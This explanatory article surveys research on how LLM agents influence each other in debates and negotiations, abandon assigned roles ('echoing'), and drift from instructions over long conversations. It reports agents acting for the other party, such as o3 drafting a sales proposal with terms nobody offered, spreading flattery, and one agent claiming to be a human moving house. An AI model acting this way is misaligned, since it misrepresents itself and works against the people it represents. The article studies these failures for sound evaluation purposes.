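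Every model first debated a copy of itself, and these self-play debates were the baseline for the mixed-play debates that followed. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Most are small and cheap, and all are well behind the best current models.

Ko and Geiping converted each message into an embedding of 384 numbers. They then subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that the result reflected how a model wrote more than what the debate was about. The three measures below use the embedding of each model's last message. For model A, this is *s*_A after debating its own copy and *m*_A after debating model B.

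The *partnerward pull* on A is the share of the distance between the two self-play endpoints that A covered in B's direction:

α_A = (*m*_A − *s*_A) · (*s*_B − *s*_A) / ‖*s*_B − *s*_A‖²

The *dominance* of A over B is the pull on B minus the pull on A:

Δ = α_B − α_A

*Contraction* is the share by which the gap between the models shrank:

*C* = 1 − ‖*m*_A − *m*_B‖ / ‖*s*_A − *s*_B‖

To illustrate the measures on a line, suppose that A ends at 0 in self-play and B ends at 10, and that after debating each other they end at 3 and 6. A has moved 3 of the 10 units towards B, so its pull is 0.3. B has moved 4 units towards A, so its pull is 0.4. B moved slightly more, so the dominance of A over B is 0.1. The gap has shrunk from 10 units to 3, so the contraction is 0.7.

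Embeddings have many dimensions, so a model can also move sideways. If A ended 3 units along the line and 8 units to one side of it, its pull would still be 0.3. But if B ended at 6 on the line, A and B would be about 8.5 units apart, and the contraction would be only 15%. Ko and Geiping therefore report sideways movement separately, as a fraction of the original gap. In this example, A's sideways movement is 0.8.

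The whole scheme assumes that each model has a characteristic place where its self-play debates end. To support this, Ko and Geiping compare one model's endpoints with those of the nearest other model. They divide the average squared distance between the two groups by the spread of the first group, and report that the result is above one for every model, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. But this ratio cannot fall below one. If *W*_A and *W*_B are the spreads of the two groups and μ_A and μ_B their centres, the average squared distance between the groups is

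*d*² = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + *W*_A + *W*_B,

and dividing that by *W*_A always gives at least one. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score two, and seven of the eight models in the comparison scored between 1.5 and 2.4.

Repeated runs provide better evidence. When Ko and Geiping reran selected self-play debates three times with different random choices, the debates ended in similar regions. The models also separated in much the same way when neither copy had a side to argue and both were "discussants". Each model therefore probably has a characteristic way of finishing, but the regions are broad and may overlap more than the reported score suggests.

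### Which models moved

Across 17 pairings (Grok and Qwen appear in both orders), the average contraction was 23.6%. Different models usually ended closer together than expected from their self-play debates but remained distinguishable. Contraction varied widely and was below 20% in nine pairings.

| Pair | Model with more influence | Dominance | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Nemotron | Claude Haiku | 0.538 | 4.0% |
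| Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku | 0.507 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash | Qwen 3.5 | 0.396 | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | 0.364 | 68.0% |
| Gemini Flash and Grok 4.1 | Gemini Flash | 0.332 | −1.3% |
| Claude Haiku and Qwen 3.5 | Claude Haiku | 0.042 | 26.9% |

Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and influenced each of its five partners more than they influenced it. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.665, followed by Nemotron with 0.588 and Gemini Flash with 0.540. The result for GPT-4.1 nano needs caution because the published list pairs it only with GPT-4o mini. GPT-4.1 nano may be easy to move in general, or it may have moved so far because its partner was a closely related model from the same developer.

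The first row of the table shows that dominance doesn't imply agreement. Nemotron moved much further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards it, yet the two finished only 4% closer together. This is possible because models also moved sideways, typically by about four fifths of the original gap (the averages ran from 0.734 for Haiku to 0.888 for Grok). Two models therefore did not simply meet somewhere between their usual styles. Some of the sideways movement must be chance, because a model that repeated a debate with the same partner would not write the same final message again.

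Chance also tends to inflate the pull. Suppose that A usually ends at 0, but that in the self-play run used as the baseline it happened to end 4 units to one side, so that the line from there to B, at 10, is slightly slanted. If B has no influence and A ends the mixed debate at 0, the formula still gives A a pull of 0.14, because the return to 0 takes A a little way along the slanted line. A model whose self-play endings vary a lot will therefore look easier to move than it is. The exact values of the pull are less reliable than the contraction, because without any influence, mixed-play endings would on average be about as far apart as self-play endings, and contraction would be close to zero.

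### Habits passed between the models more readily than opinions

An embedding doesn't show which features of the text changed, so Ko and Geiping had an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, score every message from 0 to 1 on eight traits, including agreement, flattery and comments on the conversation itself. They then compared each model's average score on a trait with a given partner to its average in self-play. The difference measures how much of the trait the partner brought out.

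Claude Haiku commented on the conversation far more than any other model. It scored 0.331 on this trait in self-play, while Qwen 3.5 scored 0.116. Other models also made more such comments when debating Haiku than when debating copies of themselves. This fits Anthropic's separate finding that half of Haiku's free conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. The same tendency seems to have carried over to structured debate and influenced Haiku's partners.

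Flattery spread in a similar way, as praise for the partner or the discussion. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 increased it most in their partners. In self-play, Grok rebutted its partner most often and agreed least, with an agreement score of 0.123, while Nemotron wrote with great intensity but still scored 0.837 on agreement.

The models' opinions changed in different ways. After every turn, each model filled in a questionnaire that scored its support for the proposition from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen often drifted towards the middle, whichever side they were assigned. In some debates, GPT started as the opponent and became more supportive. Grok stayed strongly in favour throughout. When no sides were assigned, Grok leaned towards support and Haiku stayed below the midpoint. These answers are self-reports, and a model that has just read twenty turns of its own arguments may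 answer consistently with them.

### What this means for choosing a driver

Ko and Geiping's results are a reason to test a driver with the respondent it will face. Claude Haiku's dominance was 0.538 over Nemotron and 0.042 over Qwen, so an average across partners could be misleading. A trial with two copies of one model is an even weaker guide to how the driver will behave with another developer's model.

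A driver that keeps its own conversational style is useful for some jobs, such as playing a patient to test a receptionist. But a model that strongly influences its partners also passes on its bad habits. If Haiku played the patient, the receptionist might start discussing the call instead of the appointment. Before picking a driver, a developer can let the model talk to a copy of itself for 30 turns without a task and read the transcript. If it builds procedures or keeps saying goodbye, those are the first habits to check for when it has a task.

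The debates do not show that Claude Haiku would be good at leading a conversation, because neither model was trying to get anything from the other and no score depended on the outcome. The pull measures how far a model's last message moved towards its partner's usual way of writing. A driver with a goal might adapt its tone on purpose and still achieve the goal, or it might keep its tone and agree to pay the $25 fee. Grok's debates were a mild version of the first case, since its messages came to resemble its partners' in the embeddings while the two sides' reported positions stayed apart.

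## How often does a model abandon its role and act like its partner?

A model that bargains for someone can cost that person money if it picks up its partner's habits, though the same behavior does little harm in a debate that doesn't have to reach a result. Shekkizhar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce call the extreme case *echoing*, in which a model drops its assigned identity and speaks or decides as its partner would. The role flips in CAMEL were similar, but both models there were working to complete the same task, while most of the Salesforce pairs had competing goals.

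### Customers, sellers and patients

The driver in these conversations was a customer's agent, told to book a hotel room, buy a car or order industrial supplies on good terms. The respondent was a seller's agent, told to earn as much as it could. A fourth setting, a medical check-up, paired a patient with a doctor and involved no money. Each agent had tools that matched its role. For example, the hotel's agent could look up rooms and make a booking, while the guest's agent could only assess and save offers.

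The team tested 22 customers, drawn from nine models or model series from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with different reasoning settings counted separately. (A reasoning model writes out working before it answers, and developers can set how much reasoning it does.) The team paired each customer with three sellers, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 66 pairings. They ran each configuration at least ten times and collected more than 2,500 conversations. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

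In one hotel conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro bargained for the guest and GPT-5 for the hotel. GPT-5 offered a king room with breakfast and late checkout for $145, or $140 if the guest confirmed at once. Gemini accepted the $140 rate and gave the guest's name, John Smith, and GPT-5 confirmed the booking. Gemini then replied as if it were the hotel. Its message began "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", repeated the terms, said that "we" looked forward to welcoming him, and offered more help.

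The guest lost nothing by this, because the deal was already done.

In one of the worse cases, a supply-chain conversation, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to be the buyer and GPT-4o the supplier. GPT-4o replied that its catalogue had no details on the battery cells in question. o3 then wrote a formal sales proposal for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each with delivery in 25 days, although GPT-4o had offered no such terms. The study's measure treats the two conversations alike because it records only whether a model left its role.

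### How the judge finds an echo

With thousands of conversations to read, the team used GPT-4o as an LLM judge. It received the whole conversation *H* and the two identities *I*₁ and *I*₂, and returned three things:

Judge(*H*, *I*₁, *I*₂) = (σ, *a*, *m*)

Here σ is 1 if any message was out of role and 0 otherwise, *a* is the agent responsible, and *m* is that agent's first out-of-role message. The instructions for hotel conversations list typical signs of leaving a role, such as a guest's agent confirming a booking on the hotel's behalf or welcoming guests.

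A customer that accepts a terrible price while still speaking as a customer is not echoing. Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer*, an article for business readers, uses the term more loosely. In its example, a shopper's agent returning a pair of shoes first calls a 15% restocking fee reasonable and then suggests that the shop should charge more. Under the study's definition, calling the fee reasonable is not echoing, but suggesting that the shop charge more might be, because the agent is then pursuing the shop's aims.

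To check the judge, AI researchers reviewed 150 conversations without seeing its verdicts. The sample was meant to include equal numbers of conversations with and without a reported echo. The reviewers agreed with the judge in 91.1% of cases. However, the published percentages fit a sample of 90 better than one of 150, because 82 agreements out of 90 make 91.1% and no whole number out of 150 does. If the sample was 90, the reviewers confirmed 39 of 45 reported echoes and found two that the judge had missed in the other 45 conversations. If those error rates held for every model, a reported echo rate of 70% would mean a true rate of about 62%, and a reported 5% would mean about 9%. The models would stay in the same order, with somewhat smaller gaps between them.

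The choice of judge matters more. On a separate sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28.0% of conversations, Claude Haiku in 40.9% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a sign that their reported rates may be too low. The human review doesn't support that reading, because GPT-4o had more false positives than false negatives. The other two judges may have had even more false positives.

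### Large differences between models

Averaged over the three kinds of deal, the rates ran from about 5% to about 70%, depending on the customer's model.

| Customer's model | Deals | Medical check-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 17% supplies, 25% hotels, 58% cars | 0% |
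| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% |

The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also varied by about 43 percentage points between their best and worst kinds of deal. Larger size did little to prevent role abandonment. The two Llama models, older and smaller than most of the others, did better in the deals than several much more capable ones.

Most models echoed less in the medical setting. The team suggests that the doctor's authority keeps the two roles distinct, but that doesn't explain why the smaller Llama model echoed far more as a patient than as a buyer. The failure also took a different form. After hearing the doctor's plan, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the patient, interpreted its own blood sugar readings and told the doctor that "your diabetes" might be poorly controlled. GPT-5, playing the doctor, thanked it for the details. Medical cases are harder to judge because a well-informed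 patient may legitimately discuss test results.

In all three kinds of deal, most of the echoing came from the customer's agent. The team attributes this to developers training models to serve customers but seldom to act as customers. Some support comes from *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, in which Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal signal for the user's role weakens over a long simulation. But the Salesforce comparison was uneven. It had 22 customer agents, including the very unreliable Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only three seller agents, which the team had picked partly for their low echoing. A direct test would put the same models in both roles equally often.

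Reasoning reduced echoing only a little. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and other models in 37.7%. More reasoning effort did not lower the rate, which was 32.7% at low effort, 32.8% at medium and 32.9% at high. These averages depend on which models are in each group, so comparisons within one model are more informative. In those comparisons, turning reasoning on did not eliminate echoing either.

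The models' written reasoning suggests why they switch roles. In one trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro was booking for a guest but planned to report the details "back to the user", as if the hotel were its client. Another trace expressed satisfaction that the booking was confirmed and the offer safely stored, and included a plan for a polite goodbye. The team found that the models rarely checked whether a planned message suited their role, so extra effort went into the deal instead. They also warn that such traces may justify a decision after the fact, which makes them weak evidence of its cause.

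### Late in the conversation, and out of sight

The first out-of-role message came at turn 7.6 on average. The average was turn 6.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and turn 8.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 it was around turn 3 or 4, but these models abandoned their role so rarely that their averages are based on few cases.

The team interprets the late onset of echoing as a sign that models follow their instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer, but the stage of the negotiation could also explain it. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so echoing typically began near the end, when the parties were settling the deal. That stage calls for confirmations, thanks and offers of further help, all of which a service agent would normally write. Gemini's message to Mr. Smith came at this point. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing how often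 echoing occurs at the moment of agreement in short and long negotiations.

The team looked for echoing only in the 93.2% of runs that ended with a completed transaction, so the study can't show whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fall through. It does show that most echoing happens in runs that count as successes. About a third of completed runs contained echoing, so even if every failed run did too, roughly four fifths of all echoing conversations would still count as successes.

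### Three versions of the prompt

The team wrote each identity in three versions to test whether poor instructions made the models abandon their roles. For the hotel guest, the *minimal* version says little more than that the model is a "customer agent". The *behavioral* version adds that the model should act as someone who needs a room and is comparing options. The *identity boundary* version also says that the model represents only the customer's interests and is not responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy.

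The additions helped only modestly, if at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73% in all three versions, and the OpenAI models showed no consistent pattern. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that echoing comes from a weakness in the models, which better prompts can reduce but not eliminate.

The published prompts leave room for doubt about this. "Customer agent" is an ambiguous name, since many companies use similar titles for the staff who serve customers. The rest of the guest's prompt, which is identical in all three versions, includes the sentence "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which fits a hotel clerk much better than a guest. In the strictest version, the model is booking "for yourself", which contradicts the shared instruction that it is booking on behalf of a human. The team describes this version as telling models not to adopt their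 partner's role or language, but the printed text contains no such ban. It describes whose interests count, and a model can respect those interests while still talking like a receptionist.

The experiment shows that adding one more sentence about loyalty is not enough to keep a susceptible model in its role. A clearer test would give the guest an unambiguous name, remove the clerk's instructions and forbid specific acts, such as confirming a booking. Bans can also fail, as CAMEL's models flipped roles even though the prompt included "Never flip roles!"

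### Stating the role before each message

Changing the reply format worked better than the extra instructions. The team required the model to write a short description of its role in one field, then its message in a second. The program passed on only the message. In the dental call, the driver would write something like "patient who wants to move an appointment" before each message to the receptionist. The model has therefore just written its role when it begins each message, however far back the system prompt is.

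With this format, echoing fell to about 9%. The test covered 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models in the three kinds of deal. It excluded Gemini because the Gemini 2.5 models failed when they had to combine tools with a fixed reply format. That removed the worst performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 9% should be compared with the rate for the same 24 configurations with ordinary replies, not with the rate for the full sample. Of the remaining models, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had rates of only 2 to 13% without the format, so most of the benefit must have gone to models that echoed more, such as GPT-4o.

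The format adds little overhead and the partner never sees it, so a developer loses little by trying it. A model can still fill in the wrong role, or fill in the right one and then write a message that doesn't fit that role.

### A reminder in the wrong place

The team also tried to refresh each model's identity every few turns. The program found the model's own last message in its history and added a heading, "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction", followed by the identity from the system prompt.

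This disrupted the conversation because the models treated the added text as part of how they normally wrote and began to produce it themselves. One guest's agent told the hotel "I've saved your booking details", asked whether it could help with anything else, and then included the heading and the words "You are a customer agent" in the same message. The agent had already echoed the hotel's role when the reminder appeared, and the reminder did not correct it. The team reports that the insertions often made role confusion worse but gives no rate.

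The failure is stronger evidence against the placement than against reminders in general. Text in a model's earlier messages serves as an example of what to write next, and here that text included an instruction addressed to the model. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) has since compared the timing and content of such interventions on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Have the rates held?

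Nobody seems to have rerun the Salesforce test on the models of 2026, so its rates can't be applied to them. The closest study to a replication, *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), uses the same definition of echoing but different models and a different kind of conversation. In it, a "client" with an invented life and a problem talked to a "responder" that chatted with it as an equal. The study tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine combinations of client and responder, and limited each conversation to 20 messages.

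They compared two ways of presenting the history. In the plain version, the client received a transcript with fixed labels, which did not mark its own messages as its own. Human reviewers then found these rates of echoing, from 50 conversations per pair:

| Client | With GPT-4o mini | With DeepSeek-V3.2 | With Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
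| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

In the other version, the program relabelled the history for each model, so that it saw its own messages as its own and the rest as its partner's. The human reviewers found no echoing in any of the nine pairs. An LLM judge still reported it in 3 to 24% of the same conversations, which is another reason to be careful with rates based only on a judge.

Any program that reverses the "user" and "assistant" labels for each model, as the loop for the dental call does, already makes this correction. A developer who sees frequent echoing should check the labels first, but correct labels don't prevent all echoing. The code for the Salesforce identity refresh looks for a model's own messages under "assistant", so those histories were apparently labelled correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about 70% of its deals. Luo and Laban used different models, their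 pairs had no price to settle or booking to confirm, and they told both models to write short, human-sounding messages.

Related tests on newer systems also find large differences between models. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) had voice models play pairs such as a doctor and a patient. PersonaPlex stayed in its role in only about half its runs, partly because it often never took up the role, which is a different fault from abandoning it. Raon was much more consistent. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far long coding sessions pull a model away from its usual manner. In an extension from September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 drifted most, OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Fable 5.1 came in between. The drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and did not grow afterwards, whereas the slips in the Salesforce deals came late.

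Results from a real market are somewhat reassuring. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, who did not approve individual deals. In the run that the employees honoured, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic did not measure echoing, but one agent left its role in a different way, excusing a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that it was playing a human instead of acting as a human's agent, an error that a judge looking only for the partner's language would miss.

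## Why do these conversations drift, repeat and lose their roles?

Researchers have proposed several causes. The system prompt may lose influence as the conversation grows, small patterns may build up as each message feeds into the next, and a badly labelled history may lead a model to write as the wrong speaker. Training may also have prepared the models for only one side of a conversation. Several of these causes can affect the same transcript, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

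The best evidence comes from experiments that edit a conversation's history and then let the model continue. They show that wrong labels and a model's own earlier replies can each cause failures. Training and gradual build-up are also plausible causes, but they are harder to isolate.

### Do the instructions fade?

A driver's system prompt normally stays in its context window, but it can lose influence all the same. Chat models choose each new token with the help of *attention*, a calculation that gives every earlier token a weight. The larger the weight, the more that token contributes to what the model writes next. A model runs this calculation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. In one head, the weight of token *j* when the model is at position *t* is

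α(*t*, *j*) = exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ / √*d*),

where *q*ₜ is a list of *d* numbers computed from the current position and *k*ⱼ a list computed from token *j*. The better the two lists match, the larger the weight. The weights always add up to one, so new text competes with the system prompt for a fixed total. If a head spread its attention evenly, a prompt of 50 tokens would receive half of it in a text of 100 tokens and 1% in a text of 5,000.

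Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, looked for such an effect in self-play. They connected two copies of Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model with different system prompts. For example, one copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be full of joy. The copies talked for eight rounds, each sending one message per round. The team then went back through the history, replaced the partner's message in each round with a test question, and had a program score the new answer. For the French prompt, the score was the probability that the answer was in French. The test questions never entered the real conversation, so they couldn't remind the model of its instructions.

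Across 200 conversations of eight rounds each, the model gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it was never given. It must have picked up the partner's instructions from the way the partner wrote.

To look for the cause, the team added up how much attention the system prompt received in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, over 12 conversations. In the one attention head they plot, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a message and fell sharply from one of its messages to the next. If the conversation's length were the only cause, the decline would have been smooth. The team explains the pattern mathematically for an idealised model, in which the model's own words keep its internal states within a narrow range and outside text widens that range. On this account, a driver's instructions lose influence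 mainly when the respondent replies.

Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had only shown attention and obedience falling together. Their remedy, *split-softmax*, goes a step further by changing the attention directly. If the system prompt's share is π, the method raises it to

π′ = πᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1,

and scales down everything else so that the weights still add up to one. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the rest of the conversation falls from 96% to 80%. The team reports a better balance between obedience and general performance than with two other methods, one of which repeated the system prompt before every user message.

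So increasing a model's attention to the prompt does make it follow the prompt more closely. That doesn't prove that falling attention caused the drift, because the same boost might help a model that had drifted for some other reason. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2026) also improved instruction following by steering attention, on models of several sizes, but this doesn't establish the cause of drift either. *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models* treats instructions and conversation as competing for influence, and warns that too large a boost suppresses context the model needs. For example, a driver that attended only to its goal would miss the hotel's latest offer.

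Some later findings fit poorly with simple fading. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports that models can still correctly describe an assigned personality when asked, even after they have stopped showing it in ordinary conversation. The instruction is evidently still available, but the model fails to act on it. Fading also doesn't easily explain the long coding sessions in ContextEcho, where drift appeared within the first tenth of the session and did not grow.

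Some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put models in charge of simulated investments and compared two system prompts. Only one explicitly required the model to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. GPT-5 Mini struggled to keep to the goal under the vaguer prompt but kept to it consistently under the explicit one. Most other models changed much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more under the explicit prompt. A developer should check whether the goal was clear before blaming attention.

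### A model copies its own earlier replies

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether length is the main problem by comparing conversation histories of the same length. If it is, those histories should reduce compliance by about the same amount. The team gave models an instruction that a program could verify, such as to start every response with the word "Indeed", and followed it with up to 49 exchanges of ordinary questions and answers. The earlier answers all obeyed the instruction in one version, all broke it in another, and were left unedited in a third. The model then answered a final question, and a program checked whether it complied.

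The four models were Google's Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3 8B and 70B, all from 2024. With the same kind of filler text, each model did best when the earlier answers had followed the instruction and much worse when they had broken it. Whether the earlier answers had followed it mattered more as the conversation grew. The content of those answers must explain the result, because the longest question-and-answer histories were almost the same length, averaging 4,745 tokens when the answers followed the instruction and 4,865 when they broke it.

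This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed nothing important except the replies. It suggests how one slip by a driver can lead to many. Once the patient in the dental call writes a sentence that belongs to the receptionist, that sentence stays in its history as an example of how it talks. The Salesforce team's misplaced identity reminders did harm in the same way.

The experiment doesn't explain the first mistake, because the researchers wrote bad replies into the history from the first exchange on, whereas a real driver usually starts well. Fading attention could cause the first mistake, and the driver could then make more by imitating it.

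Robinette and colleagues also tried six remedies, which improved compliance by up to 79%. Their attention-based remedy gives instructions and ordinary context separate pathways. It therefore needs access to the model's internals, as split-softmax does, and developers who rent a model over the internet don't have that access.

### Small habits that build up

Each message becomes part of the partner's input, so a habit too weak to notice in one reply could grow over many. Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* uses this idea to explain Claude's spiritual conversations.

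Alexander compares the drift in these conversations to what happens when an image is copied repeatedly. When people asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image, then to reproduce the copy, and so on, the people shown turned into grotesque racial caricatures. Alexander guesses that the system had a slight bias towards showing diverse people, which was invisible in a single picture but grew a little with each copy. Similarly, Alexander suggests that Claude learned to be friendly, open-minded and curious, and so came to play a character who is "kind of a hippie". This character just answers the question when asked about flatworm genetics, but two of them with nothing else to discuss drift towards consciousness and bliss. Alexander calls this "just a theory".

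A small calculation shows what the theory requires. Suppose that a trait grows by 5% of its current size at every turn. After 30 turns it has grown by a factor of

1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3.

If 2% of the sentences were about consciousness at the start, 8.6% would be at the end. For consciousness to fill the whole conversation in 30 turns, its share would have to grow by about 14% per turn. Alexander describes a tiny bias that accumulates over hundreds of interactions, but Claude Opus 4 usually reached that point within 30 turns. So the bias was either larger than Alexander assumes or grew fast.

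Growth also stops if something pulls the conversation back. Let *x*ₜ be the strength of the trait at turn *t*, and suppose that a task removes, at every turn, a tenth of whatever has built up above the starting level *x*₀:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 1.05 *x*ₜ − 0.10 (*x*ₜ − *x*₀)

With the task, the trait levels off at twice its starting strength. It reaches about 1.8 times that strength after 30 turns, compared with 4.3 times without the task.

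Drift levelled off in one experiment and continued in another. *Drift No More?* (2025) had a model rewrite a passage in a formal tone while a user kept asking for changes, such as a slightly more conversational style and then a personal anecdote. The model's drift from the original goal tended to level off. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, simulated students with attention problems chatted with a friend about their school day. Without any reminder, they were still losing their assigned behaviour at the last of 28 messages. The paper suggests, but does not test, that a partner's requests in a task keep bringing the goal up again, while a friend's small talk does not. If this is right, a driver is less likely to drift with a respondent that keeps returning to the task.

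The most direct evidence for build-up comes from experiments without any conversation. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovac and colleagues (2025) passed a text along a chain of models, each of which received the previous version and wrote the next. They tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text became, and found that these properties tended towards particular levels. This tendency was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger with open-ended instructions. This fits the free conversations, where the instruction "You have complete freedom" was very open-ended.

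Such chains can also end in a loop. Wang and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase their own paraphrases and found that the text ended up alternating between two versions. Once each version leads to the other, only chance or new input can end the cycle.

These experiments show that repeated processing is enough to amplify a bias, but not how much a second model adds. Korpman's monologues and Anthropic's "hi" test suggest that a second model often adds little.

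The partner does matter in some cases. For their SPASM system, Luo and Laban gave each of 500 invented clients ten conversations. To test whether the client's messages still identified the person being played, they found the most similar set of client messages from another conversation and checked whether it belonged to the same invented person. When GPT-4o mini played the client and talked to a copy of itself, the two matched 96% of the time. The figure was 82% with Qwen-Plus as the respondent and 50% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The client's model was the same each time, so the respondent must have affected how recognisable the character remained. When DeepSeek or Qwen played the client, the figure stayed at 92% or higher with every respondent.

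### Who is speaking?

Luo and Laban propose three causes of drift and echoing. The first is confusion over labels. A chat model learns in training what a user's message looks like and how an assistant should respond, so wrong labels in its history can mislead it about its role. In one of their conversations, a client worried about financial planning asked for help, then in its next message asked the respondent, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

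Their second hypothesis is that training pulls every model back towards the assistant's role. Their third is a feedback loop in which one model's slip enters the other's history, the other adapts to it, and both settle into the same manner.

SPASM stores the conversation as a neutral list of who said what and relabels it for each model before that model writes. With this change, human reviewers no longer found any echoing, so wrong labels were a cause of it in these conversations.

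Drift was harder to remove. To measure it, Luo and Laban asked the client what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it, both before the conversation and at set points during it. They compared the answers by cosine distance. Correct labels lowered the distance on all three questions for GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus, though Qwen's reduction on motivation was tiny. DeepSeek improved on values and stress but showed no reliable change on motivation. The reductions ranged from 0.006 to 0.042, and the largest was for GPT-4o mini's answers about stress.

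The experiment tests the first hypothesis better than the other two. Luo and Laban point out that correct labels might also weaken the feedback loop, because a model is less likely to continue a slip that it can recognise as its partner's. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to keep the labels correct and insert a slip by hand. Labels can't be the only cause, given how often Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in the Salesforce deals.

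### Training for the assistant's role

Chat models get little training in playing a customer who pushes back or a patient who doesn't know the answer. A driver's conversation history also fills up with examples of assistant behavior. Together, these would explain why so many drivers that fail end up offering help.

Testing the idea requires comparing a model before and after training, which is possible only if the developer publishes intermediate versions. The developers of OLMo, an open family of models, publish them. The informal survey of February 2026 ran its free self-play conversations on several of these versions, with five opening lines for each version.

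| Stage of training | What the conversations were like |
|---|---|
| Early supervised training, on example answers | Lists of what an assistant is for, with ever more postscripts |
| Late supervised training | Whole paragraphs of assistant talk, repeated word for word in every conversation |
| Preference training, on pairs of better and worse answers | Programming tutorials, a fantasy story that kept moving forward |
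| Early reinforcement learning, on scored answers | Physics, gene editing, the bioluminescence of the vampire squid |
| Late reinforcement learning | Mostly short meditative lines such as "I listen. I wait. I am." |

These results show that training affects how a conversation gets stuck. They are also evidence against a rival theory the survey set out to examine, that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it did before it learned to chat. The loops after supervised training consisted of polite assistant phrases, which the model would have learned in that training. With later training, variety rose and then fell again, but five conversations per version are too few to say exactly when.

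Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded models' internal activity as they played many characters. The main difference between the recordings was how closely each character resembled the model's default assistant character. In long conversations, the models stayed near the assistant's end of this scale when the subject was coding, but moved away from it when the conversation resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. Limiting this movement made the models more stable, which suggests that the scale reflects something that influences behaviour.

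Those models were playing the assistant and drifted away from that role, while the simulated users studied by Jeong and colleagues lost the user's role. So training doesn't always pull models back to the assistant's character. Models may instead hold their roles loosely enough for the conversation to move them in either direction, towards help and advice in a hotel booking or towards poetry in a talk about consciousness. Nobody has yet confirmed this by training otherwise identical models for different sides of a conversation and comparing how they drift in the same negotiations.

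### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Respondents lose track too, especially when a driver gives its instructions gradually. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user supply them over several messages. Models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the full instructions at once.

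Newer models still have this problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, tested nine of them on 490 scenarios. The best, Kimi K3, passed 59.6%, a model that appears to be Claude Opus 4.6 passed 58.8%, and the weakest, Qwen3.6 27B, passed 42.9%. The failures were concentrated in certain kinds of scenario:

| What the respondent has to do | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Keep track of several changing constraints | about 92% |
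| Reconcile constraints that conflict | 57% |
| Put a firm rule above a preference | 57% |
| Notice that the original plan no longer makes sense | 25% |
| Notice that the project has outgrown the user's means | 25% |

One user began with a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock. Over several messages, the user asked for barcode scanning, a link to the tills, live updates between shops and demand forecasting, and then for a timetable to build it all in a couple of months. The model wrote the timetable even though it recognised how complex the project had become.

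Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because the models tracked changing constraints well. When Chen and colleagues took cases that a model consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final question into one prompt, many of the failures disappeared. They conclude that a model's small agreements during a conversation can override requirements that it would respect if it saw them together. Summaries of the conversation so far, which should help a model that forgets, raised one model's score by 7.3% but had little effect on average.

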